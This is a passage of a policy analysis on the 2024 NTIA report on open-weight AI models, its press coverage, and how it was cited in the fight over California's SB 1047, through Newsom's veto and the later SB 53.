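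The NCSC's finding is evidence that attackers find open models useful, which in 2024 was still partly a guess. It is weaker evidence of marginal risk, because resold access to closed models seems to have served the same purpose. Without open models, some attackers would presumably have bought more of that access. They might have paid more, and the companies that host closed models could have cut off some of their accounts, but the finding doesn't show how many attacks that would have prevented.

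The NCSC also found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. NTIA had argued that the best response to a risk often doesn't involve the weights, and that looks right here. The same may not hold for biological weapons, where there is no equivalent of installing a software update.

The finding gives some support to both sides of the threshold debate. The rise became visible only after the models were public, as critics of waiting had feared. But a threshold like NTIA's example, which tracks how much expertise a person needs, might have missed it, because the main change was in how many attacks the same people could make.

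## How the press and the two sides over SB 1047 used the report

NTIA (2024) announced its report in a press release headed "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation". In the release, the agency described its recommendations as "embracing openness", and Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, used the same phrase. This language was more favorable to open models than the report itself, and much of the press coverage followed it. Within about a week, a prominent opponent of SB 1047, the California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, had cited the report against the bill.

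### The headlines

Several outlets presented the report as an endorsement. DailyAI wrote that Commerce Department policy "endorses" open models, and Broadband Breakfast's *Biden-Harris Administration Wants to Keep AI Models Open* (2024) gave much the same impression. Axios wrote that NTIA had decided open source models "should be embraced". Matt O'Brien wrote in the Associated Press article *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (2024) that the White House was "coming out in favor" of the technology.

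O'Brien's headline was one of the more accurate ones because it ended with "for now". He also reported that NTIA wanted the government to be ready to act if the risks grew. The Decoder's *U.S. government advised not to restrict open-source AI models for now* included the same qualification and explained that restrictions might come later. But its statement that the government should not "regulate or restrict" releases for the time being went too far, because NTIA had called for testing some open-weight models before release.

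The friendlier wording came largely from NTIA. Its fact sheet introduced the recommendations as "in support of making the key components of powerful AI models widely available". Reporters had to read past this opening to find the qualifications, which were a list of risk indicators, thresholds and possible restrictions on access to models.

Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, made a similar point in interviews. He told O'Brien that a year earlier there had been "a strong narrative about risk", and that the report was "more balanced" because it also showed the benefits of openness. In an interview with Axios, he compared open models with open source software, which people came to regard as safer because anyone could look for bugs. The comparison works better for accidental flaws than for misuse. People who run flawed software usually want the fix because the flaw endangers them, but someone using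 a model to plan an attack has no reason to install a version that refuses to help.

Davidson was more open about the limits of the evidence than the press release was. He told Axios that the government was taking an approach of "monitor, but not mandate" because it could not yet measure the marginal risk of open systems "very precisely". He added that it might eventually need to impose requirements. His slogan left out NTIA's proposal to make some closed-model developers undergo audits. He expected the approach to last because it had support in both parties, but President Trump revoked the underlying executive order less than six months later.

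It is partly fair to call the report an endorsement of open models. NTIA advised against restricting them and wanted continued support for them, but it had not judged them beneficial on balance. Calling the report "policy" was too strong, because NTIA was advising the President rather than announcing a decision.

The most important omission was audits and testing. Neither appears in NTIA's press release or fact sheet, O'Brien's story, the Axios interview or The Decoder's article. People who relied on this coverage and later heard the report used against a California testing bill had little way of knowing that NTIA had asked for tests too.

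### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, by Meyer and Tsang (2024), two lawyers at the firm Fenwick, describes the main duties in the version that the legislature passed in August. Developers would have had to write a safety and security plan, protect their models against unsafe modification, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

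Developers would also have had to test their models for dangerous abilities. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *Setting the Record Straight* that a developer would have to take "reasonable care" to find out whether a model could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and to reduce the risk before release.

California's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the bill's rules. Writing to Wiener on 2 August about an earlier version of the bill, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) put the penalties at 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that had just crossed the cost threshold, that would be about $10 million and $30 million.

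None of the leading open models of the time was large enough for the bill to cover. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, and the bill's threshold of 10^26 was about 2.6 times as high. According to Meyer and Tsang, no publicly known model of any kind had passed 5 × 10^25 operations by April 2024.

This exemption might not have lasted long. Andreessen Horowitz quoted an estimate that the computation used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 2.6-fold in about eight months, so the bill could well have covered Meta's next flagship model.

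Andreessen Horowitz also told Wiener that at least three existing models, including Llama 3.1 405B, already exceeded one of the bill's thresholds. This was misleading because that threshold, 3 × 10^25 operations, applied to computation spent on fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B from scratch, with less than half the computation that would have brought a new model under the bill.

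### Who cited the report

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose in Congress and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the clearest use of the report. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she warned that developers would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for other people's misuse. She also argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer "could pull the plug at any time".

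Lofgren acknowledged that the dangers of open models might justify such precautions, "[b]ut current evidence suggests otherwise". In support, she cited NTIA's advice not to restrict open-weight models "at this time" and to monitor them instead. She described the advice correctly but drew a stronger conclusion than NTIA, which had found too little evidence to justify restrictions but had not found evidence that precautions were unjustified. She also did not mention audits or testing before release, the parts of the report closest to Wiener's proposal.

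Wiener replied four days later in Safe Secure AI's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He defended the bill's focus on catastrophic risks, listed other California bills on deepfakes and discrimination, and argued that states had to act because Congress had not. He cited Biden's executive order and new draft guidance from NIST, but not the NTIA report. He could fairly easily have replied that NTIA had been discussing current models, while his bill was about larger ones.

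Most of the other prominent opponents made similar arguments without citing the report. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) predicted that a "kill switch" would devastate open source development and that students would lose access to the models they study, but she did not mention NTIA. Andreessen Horowitz, writing three days after the report came out, cited only its own March comment to the agency. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August and likewise cited a March letter to NTIA, though Mozilla had welcomed the report. They compared the bill to asking the maker of a word processor to guarantee that nobody would use it to write a ransom note.

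Trade groups also did not mention the report. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight organisations called the harms "entirely theoretical" and wanted the state to punish people who misuse AI instead. SIIA and CTA (2024), which represent software and consumer technology companies, argued that there were no standards yet for measuring the risks. Meta made the same complaint to Wiener and objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter and its own comment to NTIA when it wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom.

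Transformer pointed out that Li's start-up had raised money from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, that Google was Lofgren's largest donor, and that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz had made Lofgren's letter public on Twitter. These connections are a reason to check the opponents' claims carefully, but they don't show whether the claims were right.

Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill, a step that GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called rare. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) repeated to the speaker of the State Assembly their argument that the bill had too little evidence behind it, but this time they did not cite NTIA.

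Some commentators compared the report with SB 1047 without using it to campaign for or against the bill. CSET (2024) saw a "stark contrast" between NTIA's recommendations and measures such as SB 1047, which it thought would probably limit the distribution of some open models. Meyer and Tsang thought NTIA leaned towards dealing with harm where people use AI, such as in weapons or cyberattacks, while California wanted to regulate the models themselves. They also associated NTIA with the executive order's threshold of 10^26 operations, although NTIA had warned against relying on training computation alone.

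### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Roll Call (2024) reported that the bill's opponents had included Google, Mozilla and the eight House Democrats. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he rejected any solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in Engadget, *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*).

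That sounds much like NTIA's case for collecting evidence first. Lofgren welcomed the veto in similar terms, saying that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). But many opponents had asked for better evidence without citing NTIA, so the resemblance does not show that the report influenced Newsom. Wiener, in a California State Senate press release, called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

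### Whether the report counted against the bill

The best argument for Lofgren's use of the report is that SB 1047 might have led developers to keep weights private even though it didn't ban releasing them. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse, yet anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. Gandhi pointed out that responsibility would pass to another developer who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning the model. But removing safeguards can cost far less, about $200 for Llama 2 70B. The original developer would still have been responsible after such a cheap change, and its lawyers might well have advised against publishing the weights.

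Meyer and Tsang thought it would also be hard to define reasonable protection against unsafe modifications when a developer wants the public to modify its model. If the bill discouraged releases in this way, it would have had some of the drawbacks that NTIA wanted to avoid until there was better evidence.

The objection to the shutdown duty was weaker. Andreessen Horowitz read the July text as applying the duty to every covered model, even those the developer no longer controlled. Wiener insisted that the duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, for example through an open release. The version that passed limited the duty to models the developer "controlled", though Meyer and Tsang thought it might remain unclear what control meant for published weights.

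Li and Lofgren were probably wrong to fear that developers would switch off models that other people had built on. If the shutdown duty had applied to downloaded copies, developers would probably have released fewer models, because they cannot delete those copies. If it had not, people who had downloaded a model could have kept using it. Customers who used a model on its developer's servers could have lost access, but they already face that risk with closed models.

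The report also partly supported the complaint that the bill's thresholds were arbitrary. Li objected that the bill regulated models by computation or cost instead of addressing harms such as bias and deepfakes, and NTIA had found that smaller models could be dangerous too. But exempting small models also spares most universities and start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz replied that many AI start-ups had raised more than $100 million, though a start-up that raises that much does not necessarily spend it on training one model.

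Lofgren and Eshoo wanted the federal government to control the physical tools needed to make weapons. NTIA's worked example also included this as an option, alongside restrictions on models. The two representatives also argued that a developer in another state could publish a model that Californians would download, and NTIA had made a similar point about other countries. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, which would include most large American companies but not necessarily a foreign one.

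The report is much less useful against the rest of the bill. NTIA advised against restricting models that were available in July 2024, while SB 1047 targeted models larger than any then known. The bill also covered closed models, and NTIA's advice on open weights did not imply that developers of closed models should be free to skip safety tests. NTIA had itself asked for audits of some closed models. The bill did not require developers to get a licence or government approval before release, which was one of the stronger restrictions NTIA had kept as options for later.

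SB 1047 would also have produced some of the evidence NTIA wanted, by requiring developers to test their largest models and document how they managed the risks. Even Lofgren and Eshoo praised the amended bill's public reporting requirements for making the risks of advanced models easier to see. The report was therefore a poor argument for abandoning the whole bill, though it was a reasonable one against the liability rules for open models. A bill that kept the testing and reporting requirements but had lighter liability for open releases would have fitted NTIA's recommendations fairly well.

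### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom proposed that a group of researchers led by Li suggest new rules (Fortune, 2024). The next bill, SB 53, drew directly on the expert report Newsom had commissioned, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. He signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (Matsui, 2025).

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and information about their models, and it protects whistleblowers. Transformer reported that legislators had dropped SB 1047's controversial liability for catastrophic harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and gave developers that make less than $500 million a lighter reporting duty.

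Transformer described no separate rules for open-weight models in SB 53. A developer can meet the law's main publication duties without controlling every copy of its weights, so SB 53 is much easier to reconcile with open release than SB 1047. A judge might still use published safety policies to decide what counts as reasonable care.

Like NTIA's plan, SB 53 makes companies disclose information and does not restrict the release of weights. But legislators removed independent audits from the bill, which NTIA had favoured for some closed models. Transformer concluded that catching a company that broke its own safety policy would depend almost entirely on whistleblowers. Developers must give the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. If those models are more capable than public ones, this could give California early notice of what open-weight models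 may soon be able to do, though outside researchers will not be able to check the summaries.
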